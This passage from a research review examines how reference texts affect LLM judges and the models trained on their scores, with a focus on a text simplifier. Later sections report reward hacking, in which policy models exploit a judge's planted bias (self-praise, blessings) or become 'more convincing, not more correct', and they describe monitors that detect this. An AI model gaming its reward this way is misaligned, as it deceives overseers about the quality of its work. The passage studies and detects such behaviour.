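| Fragments left in English | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Translation into the wrong language | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Replaced by a neighbouring passage | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Neighbouring passage added | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
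| Meaning reversed by negation | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Names swapped | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

A fair metric would give a translation the same score with a good reference as with a bad one, because the translation has not changed. Kim and colleagues instead treat a low violation rate as a sign of robustness, because the metric has distinguished the two references. A rate near zero usually means that the score fell when the reference got worse. Typing errors in the reference lowered the translations' scores by an average of 20 points out of 100 on chrF and 0.33 out of 1 on XCOMET, which penalizes the system under evaluation for mistakes it didn't make.

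The name-swap results are harder to explain. Against references with swapped names, chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points. Changing a name should normally lower the score, because a translation with the correct name then shares fewer characters with the reference. The paper's German example suggests that rewording raised the scores. Its damaged version rewords the whole sentence, and the English original, about a battery that lasts four hours, contains no name. The increase was also largest where the fewest names had changed (49 points) and smallest where the most had (33 points). This would make sense if rewording had brought the references closer to the machine translations and each swapped name had then removed some of the overlap.

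The 0.98 for chrF is therefore weak evidence that the metric rewards wrong names. Rewording may have affected the 0.23 for MetricX-24 too, although its scores fell on average when names were swapped.

A bad reference can apparently take many points off every system's score without changing the systems' order much. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems (36 pairs) against clean and damaged references. For five of the seven kinds of damage, no metric reversed the order of more than two pairs. Swapped names reversed six to eight pairs for chrF, depending on the language, and one to three for MetricX-24. References in the wrong language reversed three or four pairs for MetricX-24 but at most one for chrF.

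Kim and colleagues also looked at errors made by human translators. They scored one human English–German translation using another as the reference, and included only passages where the scored translation had no marked errors. XCOMET gave these translations an average of 0.961 when the reference also had no marked errors and 0.910 when it had some. This drop cannot be attributed to the reference, because a related metric that used the source but no reference fell by even more, from 0.963 to 0.895. The passages with flawed references may have been harder to translate or score.

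Metrics still depend on the reference when they are also given the source. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. COMET, a widely used trained metric, gave the translations an average score of 0.88 with the correct texts, 0.84 with the wrong source and 0.45 with the wrong reference. The wrong reference lowered the score about ten times as much as the wrong source did. XCOMET and MetricX-24 were more balanced, and for translations out of English, MetricX-24 responded about equally to both changes.

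A prompted judge might do better than these metrics, because it can be told that the reference may be wrong. But it might not, since the judges at Durham often took marks off correct physics answers when the official solution was false. Kim and colleagues tested a prompted model, Qwen3.5-27B, with damaged references, but they asked it to translate rather than judge. When the reference in its prompt was damaged, its translations usually moved much further from the clean reference. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the model following the damage. But the distance was nearly the same for six very different kinds of damage, so the model may instead have stopped copying the reference and written its own translation.

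The same arithmetic applies to judges. If a judge gives any weight to similarity, a candidate that corrects a fault in the reference loses some points for the correction. With w at 20, a correction that lowers similarity by 0.1 has to improve the text by more than 2 points to raise the candidate's score. We cannot infer the size of w for a prompted judge from the trained metrics.

Re-RIGHT's originals are decent references for naturalness because they come from Wikipedia's best articles. They are too difficult for beginners, but the coherence score is not supposed to measure difficulty. The risk would be greater for a simplifier of badly written sources, such as official letters, because a judge that rewarded similarity would deduct points for removing the clumsy phrasing that made them hard to read.

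## How judges with and without references compare with human judgement

A judge that rewards similarity can agree with people more often than a judge that sees no reference, when the reference is good and the better candidates usually resemble it. The best evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who tested the RefEval and RefMatch prompts described earlier.

Eleven open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, judged pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had marked the better answer. One dataset is adversarial, pairing an answer that follows the instruction with an attractive one that doesn't. GPT-4o wrote the references. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and guessing would score about 50%. The last column shows GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge using its own references.

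| Prompt | Reference | 11 open judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt from earlier research | No | 72.3% | 86.9% |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt | No | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| Earlier prompt with little guidance on using the reference | Yes | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| RefMatch (pick the closer answer) | Yes | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| RefEval (use the reference as a guide) | Yes | 79.1% | 87.6% |

For the open judges, providing a reference with little guidance added less than two points to the basic prompt's result, while telling them simply to pick the answer closer to the reference added more than five.

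Similarity helps here because it is a clue to quality. GPT-4o usually follows instructions well, so an answer that fails to follow them tends to differ from GPT-4o's. The reference also gives a weak judge facts it may lack. On the adversarial dataset, accuracy rose from 67.8% with Shi and colleagues' reference-free prompt to 74.1% with RefMatch.

But a judge with a reference can be more accurate on average and still penalise good answers that differ from the reference. Suppose the better answer is closer to the reference in 900 of 1,000 pairs and further from it in the other 100. A judge without a reference picks the better answer 74% of the time in both groups. A judge that always picks the closer answer is right in 90% of all pairs, but in none of the 100 where the better answer is further away. In text simplification, such pairs could easily be the majority, because the reference is the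 text that needs changing.

GPT-4o's own results suggest that this drawback is real. Its references could add little information that it didn't already have, and RefMatch lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points compared with the basic prompt. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that includes many open-ended requests, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 76.0%. Faulty references explain some of the loss. When people corrected the references for the adversarial dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy with RefMatch rose from 84.2% to 85.9%, just above the 85.4% it scored with no reference. With the corrected references, RefEval reached 88.4%.

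Weaker judges generally gained more from RefEval. Compared with Shi and colleagues' reference-free prompt, it raised Mistral-Nemo's accuracy from 63.7% to 73.2% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 71.8% to 79.4%, while Llama-3.1-70B gained only 0.3 points and Qwen-2.5-14B lost 0.9. References from a weaker model also helped. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% without references, 85.0% with references from the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, and 85.6% with GPT-4o's.

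References also improved pointwise scoring. Shi and colleagues had judges score each answer separately from 1 to 5 and counted the answer with the higher score as the winner. References raised the open judges' average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%, and that of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 80.0% to 81.7%. References may help partly by spreading the scores out. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their scores for single answers bunched near the top of the scale when they had no reference, because most answers look good in isolation. The scores also varied from run to run.

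### When the judge can't answer the question itself

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined how much a judge depends on already knowing the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses correct or incorrect. The researchers left out the 14% on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

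Five of the models then acted as judges. Krumdick and colleagues separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows how well four of the judges agreed with the experts when choosing the correct response from a pair, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement). The three numbers are the agreement with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference.

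| Judge | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 / 0.88 / 0.91 | −0.08 / −0.08 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.63 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with human judgement much less on questions it could not answer correctly itself. Giving a judge its own wrong answer as the reference usually lowered agreement further, while a human-written answer restored most of the lost agreement. With a human-written reference, even the small Qwen model could judge better than GPT-4o without a reference.

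Agreement with human judgement depended most on whether the reference was correct. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, average agreement was 0.69 when judges were given human-written references and 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's answers, which the experts had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 when people had edited the reference to make it wrong. Occasionally a judge identified the reference as wrong and overruled it, but most judges, like those at Durham, marked down many correct responses. References can also be wrong unintentionally. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions were incorrect or had invalid reasoning.

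These results may somewhat overstate the benefit of human references, because the experts saw the same references when they marked the responses. If a reference led the experts to reject an acceptable alternative, a judge using it would probably make the same mistake, and this would count as agreement. This is a minor problem for accounting questions with one right answer, but it would be a serious one for fluency, where people shown a polished original might penalize a plain rewrite just as the judge does.

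Judging fluency also requires much less outside knowledge. For example, Qwen3-14B, which scored Re-RIGHT's rewrites in training, does not need information about who invented pigeon photography to detect an awkward sentence about it.

### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

A reference can be correct and still omit other good answers, which a judge may then reject. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, a judge given only a list of accepted answers to each factual question wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted 5. Most of the wrong rejections happened because the lists were incomplete.

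Judges with retrieved facts scored the correct but unlisted answers mentioned earlier about twice as high as judges with only the list did. Based on this, the researchers built a grader called FactForm. It first checks whether an answer matches the list. If not, it uses a short note compiled from Wikipedia. A separate model call writes the note from the question alone, so the candidate can't influence it. The judge fills in a form with fixed options, and a program turns the choices into a score.

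The researchers tested FactForm on 998 new answers and had people check the facts in 400 of them. They estimated that about 30% of the answers marked wrong by the dataset's reference-based labels were in fact right, while only about 4% of those marked right were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best judge with only the list took an average of 0.198 off correct answers and gave wrong ones 0.027. FactForm's figures were 0.082 and 0.073, so it penalized correct answers much less but gave wrong ones more credit. The simpler judge was more accurate on answers that the dataset's labels marked correct, which suggests that a complete and current reference is hard to improve on.

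*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the same imbalance on legal questions with official answers. The judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected another 10.8% that the raters had accepted, and accepted the remaining 0.9%, which they had rejected. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the judge required.

Every reference is an incomplete guide to style, since it contains only one of many possible wordings. News summaries have a similar problem, because two good summaries of an article may include different facts. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked a judge to find sentences with factual errors in such summaries. The judge wrongly flagged 80% of the correct sentences when it saw only the summary, and 31% when it also saw the article. Adding a good human-written summary to the article raised the figure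 to 70%.

The judge seems to have relied on the reference summary even though it had the article. Comparing two short texts of the same kind is easier than searching a long one, and a true sentence looks unsupported if the reference summary doesn't mention it. This is Kumar and colleagues' interpretation, which they did not test separately. The result comes from one judge and one set of summaries, though two repeat runs gave much the same accuracy.

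On questions with a single correct answer, they found the reverse. The judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with the relevant facts and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. They conclude that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many.

In Re-RIGHT, the original text has the same role as the article, since the rewrite is supposed to be faithful to it. Seeing the original would clearly help a judge score meaning, but a judge doesn't need it to score naturalness, and it is only one of many possible samples of good prose.

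### References made from the candidate

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RevisEval*, tried to keep the benefits of a reference without penalizing candidates for taking a different approach. A language model first revises the candidate to correct its faults, guided by the instruction and the scoring criteria. The judge then scores the original candidate, using the revision as the reference. A good but unusual candidate needs few changes, so its reference is similar to it. Ma and colleagues' corrected machine translations followed the same principle, but professional translators made the revisions.

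For scoring tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human ratings using Kendall's tau. The similarity column gives the BERTScore between the candidates and the ordinary human-written references, rescaled to a percentage.

| Task | Similarity | No reference | Human reference | Revised candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65 | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Turning data into text | 59 | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
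| Summaries | 24 | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
| Story endings | 13 | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |

Human references helped judges most in translation, where the references were most similar to the candidates, and made judges less accurate in story writing, where they were least similar. The drop was larger for a Llama 8B model the researchers had trained as a judge. Its correlation with human judgement on stories was 0.257 without a reference, 0.088 with a human reference, and 0.260 with a revised candidate as the reference.

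One story in the paper begins with a two-year-old eating an apple. The candidate continues with a boy who brings apples from his class and drops them, while in the human reference someone chokes on a piece of apple. People gave the candidate 3.8. GPT-4 gave it 1 with the human reference and wrote that it was "not fluent and lacks coherence in comparison to the reference output". With a revised version of the candidate as the reference, GPT-4 gave it 3. But GPT-4 also gave it 1 with no reference, so the human reference doesn't explain the low score. GPT-4 did, however, explain a fluency score by comparing the candidate with a text that tells a different story.

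To make a reference for pairwise comparison, the system picks one of the two candidates at random and revises it, using the other for guidance. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4 matched human choices 70.9% of the time with no reference, 67.7% with an answer GPT-4 had written and 72.9% with the revised candidate. On LLMBar, where usually only one kind of answer follows the instruction, agreement rose from 72.6% with no reference to 79.9% with the GPT-4 answer and 79.0% with the revised candidate.

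Revised candidates may help the judge for reasons other than their closeness to the original. A model has to find a text's faults to revise it, and that step could improve the score by itself. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from more computation by running the judge three times without a reference and taking a majority vote. GPT-4 still did worse than with revised candidates. But voting doesn't require the judge to look for faults, so closeness and fault-finding both remain possible explanations.

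The reviser could correct awkward English in a simplifier's output while keeping the target level. "Taking photos from the air" would then appear in the reference, so using it would not lower the score. But the reviser would have to avoid restoring difficult words, and training would need a separate revision of each of the eight candidates. Those eight references might differ in quality, which would add noise to the comparison within the group. Zhang and colleagues did not test simplification.

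### Two texts side by side

Comparative prompting shows the judge a second text, which may change the score for reasons unrelated to similarity. The closest evidence comes from pairwise comparison. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) argued that judges pay more attention to superficial features, such as length and confident tone, when they see two answers together. They tested models that are now old on 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar and 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The numbers are percentages of verdicts that matched human ones, for pointwise scoring, pairwise comparison and PRePair, their method for combining the two.

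| Judge | Adversarial pairs | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 / 36.1 / 54.2 | 51.6 / 60.7 / 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 / 68.0 / 78.1 | 61.7 / 67.2 / 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 / 77.7 / 80.9 | 54.6 / 67.9 / 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 85.9 / 86.2 | 52.3 / 69.4 / 69.5 |

Pairwise comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately on the adversarial pairs, but better on the ordinary ones. Ties probably explain part of its advantage on ordinary pairs, since two answers that both score 8 give no winner. The researchers also read the explanations for 100 mistaken pairwise verdicts, and 64 of them accurately described the weaknesses of the worse answer, even though the judge had chosen it.

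PRePair has the judge analyse each answer without seeing the other, then includes both analyses in the prompt when the judge compares the answers. Separating the analyses seems to matter, because when GPT-4o-mini wrote the same kind of analyses with both answers in the prompt, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 68.7%, almost the same as in ordinary pairwise comparison.

Shi and colleagues later tested PRePair as a baseline, and their results largely agree. For the 11 open judges, PRePair raised accuracy on the adversarial dataset from 61.7% to 71.5% but lowered it on MT-Bench from 74.6% to 72.6%. With GPT-4o as the judge, PRePair's average over all five datasets was one point lower than the basic prompt's. PRePair therefore helps weaker judges resist misleading answers but makes them slightly less accurate on ordinary ones.

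Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took the answer that a judge had liked less and had a model rewrite it to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judge then switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time in pairwise comparison, but only 9% of the time when it scored the answers separately. The researchers also gave four judges pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them.

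Some of this stability comes from coarse scoring. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs that had tied under pointwise scoring even though one answer was better. Pairwise comparison picked a winner for almost all of them and was right 78.5% of the time. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that pairwise judges often reversed their choice on repeated runs when pointwise scores showed almost no difference. Direct comparison magnifies small differences, which is useful when they are differences in quality.

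Re-RIGHT's judge doesn't choose between its two texts, so these results apply only loosely. But one text is a polished Wikipedia passage and the other may be a plain version for beginners. If presenting the texts together makes the difference in sophistication more noticeable, the rewrite could lose points for being plain. PRePair could be adapted to this prompt by having the judge assess the rewrite alone before receiving the original.

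### Human checks on coherence and simplification judges

Little research has compared such judges with people, and none of the studies below has a judge score the same simplifications with and without the originals. Zhang and colleagues' experiments come closest, because they used summaries that people had rated for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. Giving GPT-4 a human-written reference barely changed its agreement with those ratings (0.318 without, 0.326 with), but the published figures combine all four qualities, so a penalty affecting only coherence might not show up.

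For text simplification, *DETECT* (2025) had three experts rate 360 German examples. The LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the experts' for meaning, 0.45 for fluency and only 0.28 for simplicity. The judge also distinguished poorly between these qualities. Its simplicity scores had a correlation of 0.94 with its fluency scores and 0.82 with its meaning scores, whereas the experts' simplicity and meaning scores had a correlation of 0.25. This judge's fluency scores would be a poor way to detect small changes in how well a text reads.

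LLM judges of coherence in other kinds of text show similarly moderate agreement with people. In *T1-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents, the judge's rank correlation with human coherence ratings was 0.457 over 60 conversations. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found sharper disagreement over three groups of reasoning texts that differed in how consistently they stuck to one ethical framework. People gave all three groups almost the same average coherence rating, about 81 out of 100, while an LLM judge scoring a sample of 36 texts gave them averages of 92, 65 and 60. The sample is small, but it suggests that a judge can take many coherence points off for variation that readers don't mind.

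Judges can also be wrong about the general level of fluency. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), people gave 88% of a set of news summaries the top fluency score of 5, while Gemini Flash gave 5 to only 1% and most often gave 3. After the researchers put four scored examples in the prompt, it gave 5 to 68%. The examples brought the model's scores closer to people's, as they did with the Durham essays, but did not necessarily improve the ranking.

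*Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025) argues that fluency scores have become less informative for simplification because the best models rarely write badly. The argument applies less to a 4-billion-parameter model restricted to beginners' vocabulary, because its A1 rewrites contain obvious errors.

The most suggestive result comes from *German4All* (2025), a dataset of German texts rewritten at several levels of difficulty. The researchers showed an LLM judge both the original and the rewrite, and asked it the same questions they had asked people. Its ratings generally followed a similar pattern to the human ones, but it seemed stricter about lost information at the easier levels, where rewrites differ most from their originals. A penalty for differing from the original would produce this extra strictness. The comparison is loose because people rated only a small share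 of the more than 131,000 pairs the judge rated, and because the question was about content rather than fluency.

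## What happens when models are trained on judges' scores

Researchers measure a judge's agreement with people on a fixed set of texts. In training, the policy model writes the texts, and each update makes it write more of whatever scored well. A bias that changes few verdicts on the fixed set can matter much more in training, because the policy model learns to write the kind of text that the judge overrates.

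GRPO can also amplify a small bias. Suppose a judge scores eight equally good rewrites and gives 81 to the four closest to the source and 80 to the others. The average is 80.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the closer rewrites are one standard deviation above average. If the bias were ten times as large, with scores of 90 and 80, they would still be one standard deviation above. In practice, noise and real differences in quality would hide a one-point bias in most groups. But unlike noise, the bias consistently favours closer rewrites, so its effect builds up over thousands of updates.

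### A bias added on purpose

In reward hacking, a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's bias, without improving the true quality of its answers. To observe this during training, Wang, Hao and colleagues used the known bias mentioned earlier. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained a chosen feature. The feature was certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout.

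The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on health questions, once with each feature. In six of the eight runs, the reward kept climbing while the normal score levelled off or fell. To find when the hacking started, they looked for the first step at which the gap between the two scores was large and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. The table compares that step with the odds ratio described earlier, which measures how strongly the feature was associated with success at the start of training.

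| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Hacking began sooner when the feature was more common in successful answers. A likely reason is that training reinforces the feature along with the good answers it appears in. Once hacking began, the feature usually spread quickly. The layout spread most slowly. It was also the hardest feature to produce, as the untrained model produced it only 66% of the time when asked.

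The hacking hurt the model's performance on a health benchmark. Training without an added bias raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

A policy model would probably learn early in training to exploit a judge's bias toward similarity to a source text. At that stage, rewrites that stay close to polished prose probably do read better, and keeping a phrase is easier than replacing it. However, Wang and colleagues did not test a similarity bonus, and the vocabulary reward in Re-RIGHT pushes the model away from similarity.

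Developers normally have no unbiased score for comparison, so Wang and colleagues also built an agent to search for changes between early and late training. It was given only the prompts, answers, grading criteria and total scores. The agent detected the hacking in all six runs, and its best version misjudged the timing by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. A simplifier's developers could likewise check whether its rewrites become more like their sources as the coherence score rises.

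### Preference training with a reference

Shi and colleagues tested whether giving a judge references improves the models trained on its verdicts. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 general instructions for about $40. The researchers first fine-tuned two models on these answers, training them to reproduce the text token by token. Each fine-tuned model then wrote five new answers per instruction and judged them itself, comparing all ten pairs. The best and worst answers became a training pair for DPO.

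Other versions ranked the answers by ROUGE (a measure of word overlap with the reference), by BERTScore, or by ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model. The scores below are win rates against GPT-4's answers on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks, in that order.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on references only | 53.9 / 42.2 | 48.8 / 56.5 |
| Then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 / 52.1 | 50.9 / 67.4 |
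| Then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 / 53.0 | 55.3 / 64.5 |
| Then DPO with a judge, no reference | 67.5 / 53.8 | 65.1 / 71.8 |
| Then DPO with a judge and reference | 73.1 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 74.1 |
| Then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 / 58.6 | 66.8 / 72.2 |

The judge with a reference beat the judge without one in every column, by 2.3 to 5.6 points. ROUGE and BERTScore used the same references and did worse than either judge, so similarity to the reference was a poorer guide than a judge's score. In one case, Llama on Arena-Hard, BERTScore came within a point of the judge without a reference.

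These gains could partly come from models learning to sound like DeepSeek-V3. The RefEval prompt made judges agree with people more often, but it also instructs them to consider how closely an answer matches the reference and to discourage content that goes beyond it. The final scores came from GPT-4 models, which may favor DeepSeek-V3's style regardless of answer quality, so the win rates don't show how much of the gain came from better answers.

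On creative tasks, the reference helped Llama considerably but helped Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suggest that references are harder to use well in open-ended work, and that Llama did better because it had already had more training in following instructions. If judges penalize answers for differing from the reference, that could also reduce the benefit on creative tasks, where good answers vary most, but this explanation would have to account for Llama's gain.

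The quality of the references mattered a great deal. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, Llama's AlpacaEval score after training with the reference-guided judge fell from 73.1 to 44.4. Its score after training with the reference-free judge fell almost as far, from 67.5 to 42.6. Both versions began with fine-tuning on the references, so most of the loss probably came from that stage.

### Word overlap as the whole reward

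In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU itself as the reward in GRPO. They trained on 5,000 instructions, mostly for writing tasks, on which the untrained model's answers overlapped least with the references. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on references | GRPO with a reward model | GRPO with BLEU |
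|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training on BLEU scores worked nearly as well as training on the reward model's scores for one Qwen model, and slightly better for Llama. On creative tasks, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU, 67.2 with the reward model and 60.4 with fine-tuning. Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

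This is surprising for a metric that scores a good paraphrase near zero. The reason is probably that the policy model isn't given the reference, so it can't copy it. It can only learn what tends to raise overlap across thousands of instructions, such as a suitable length, clear formatting and correct facts. A simplifier can always copy, because the source text is both the policy model's input and the judge's reference. This is why Re-RIGHT needs a copying penalty.

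*Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) had to deal with both situations, because its reward, SARI, uses the source, which the model sees, and a human simplification, which it doesn't. The reward runs from 0 to 1 and is reduced by 0.5 when the model returns the source unchanged but the human simplification is different. That deduction is ten times Re-RIGHT's largest copying penalty, though it applies only to exact copies. The researchers also added a length penalty, because extra text was more likely to match words in the unseen simplification.

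*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later got worse results using BLEU as a reward for the same two sizes of Qwen model. Models trained this way scored lower than models given ordinary fine-tuning (23.8 against 26.7 for the smaller size and 31.6 against 36.3 for the larger). Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of training instructions. The later study picked its 10,000 at random, whereas Chang and colleagues had found that BLEU worked best on instructions where overlap started low.

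Jiang and colleagues proposed a reward that compares less of the text. A language model picks out keywords that make up about 15% of the reference, and a program checks whether they appear in the same order in the answer. Other programs check features such as length and layout. With this reward, the smaller model scored 31.1. When the researchers ignored the order and counted how many keywords appeared, the model scored only 17.8, because it learned to write extremely long answers that mentioned as many keywords as possible.

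### Copying, variety and style

Jiang and colleagues also measured whether their reference-based reward made models copy or write less varied answers. They compared answers with references on 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 new ones. The fine-tuned model's answers shared more wording with the references on the training prompts, but not on the new ones. The model trained with their reward had about the same overlap on both sets, so fine-tuning led to more memorization than the reward did.

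To measure variety, Jiang and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and calculated Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the answers share. It was 24.0 after training with their reward, 23.9 with a reward model and 23.7 for the developer's own instruction-tuned version. A reward based on references therefore doesn't have to make answers more alike. The result may not carry over to an LLM judge, whose scores can depend on tone and phrasing that their programs don't check. Self-BLEU also wouldn't show whether a model always imitated the reference's tone while varying its wording.

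Training can strengthen a stylistic habit that doesn't come from the references. After training with BLEU, Chang and colleagues' smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references did. The researchers think GRPO amplified a slight tendency the model already had. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also warns that reinforcement learning often makes open-ended writing rigid and repetitive, and adds a reward for answers that differ in meaning from others in their group. Since training can reduce variety for reasons other than copying, evidence of copying would have to show that a model's answers had become more like its references in particular.

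### Training without a reference

Removing the reference creates a different danger, because nothing then ties the judge's score to a correct answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model write answers to grade-school maths problems and judge them without the correct answers. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted, and used the correct answers only to check accuracy.

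In one run with Gemma-3-12B, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 65.2% to 81.3%, while maths accuracy went from 24.2% to 23.4%. Acceptance rose to between 81% and 86% in three of the five Gemma runs, but fell to 60% and 64% in the other two. With Qwen3-4B, acceptance rose from 72% to an average of 94% over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

Accuracy was low because the prompts suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. A judge's acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When Qwen3-4B was allowed to reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and after training the judge's acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by less than 9 points.

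Using several judges didn't solve the problem. In one run, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the trained Qwen model's wrong answers. In a smaller test, a judge told to work out the answer for itself still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. Zhou then trained models with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer and accepted only matching answers. This prevented the inflation in all three Gemma runs that used it, but accuracy did not improve.

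In effect, the judge in this remedy writes its own reference. This helps only if the judge can solve the problem, as Krumdick and colleagues' results would suggest. On programming tasks, writing a solution first made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly less reliable but helped one with 8 billion. The method also needs answers that a program can check for an exact match. A judge of naturalness could write its own version of a passage, but a good rewrite would not have to match that version.

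A more capable judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models with GRPO in 12 combinations of model and reference-free judge. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where it was recorded, but average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points. Accuracy fell sharply under the weakest judges, in one case from 33% to 2%, and stayed flat under a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters. Directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave no clear gain for the smaller one, so the judges don't fully explain the smaller model's lack of progress.

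### What a model inherits from its judge

A judge's mistakes matter most if the trained model repeats them on new material. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs. Models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They received a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for an answer it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

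When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question but made few related errors elsewhere. Correct knowledge barely spread either, adding about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

When a judge rejected nearly all the answers to one kind of question, the trained model stopped answering other questions of that kind. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A judge set to be strict rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the former-state capitals that it had answered correctly before and that had not appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer to 94% of the questions it had refused, so the knowledge was still there.

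To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. With a less strict grader, the model refused 5% of questions about the new capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five judges caused about the same loss as a single judge, because the judges shared the doubt. A judge that saw the reference answer caused no loss. The usual measures of accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem.

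Preferences about the form of an answer spread to new questions too. When a grader rewarded long answers, models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A preference for the source's wording is also about form, so a simplifier could plausibly learn it as a general rule and apply it to new passages. It might also exaggerate the rule, as Llama did when it refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. These experiments used short factual answers, so they show how such a bias could spread but don't establish that it does in rewriting.

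### Keeping fluency separate from the original

For factual questions, a reference answer protects the judge from accepting convincing errors and pulls the model trained on the judge's scores towards the right answer. In simplification, the original text is a good check on meaning, but it also pulls the model towards wording that the task requires it to simplify. One response is to give the judge the original when it scores meaning and withhold it when it scores fluency.

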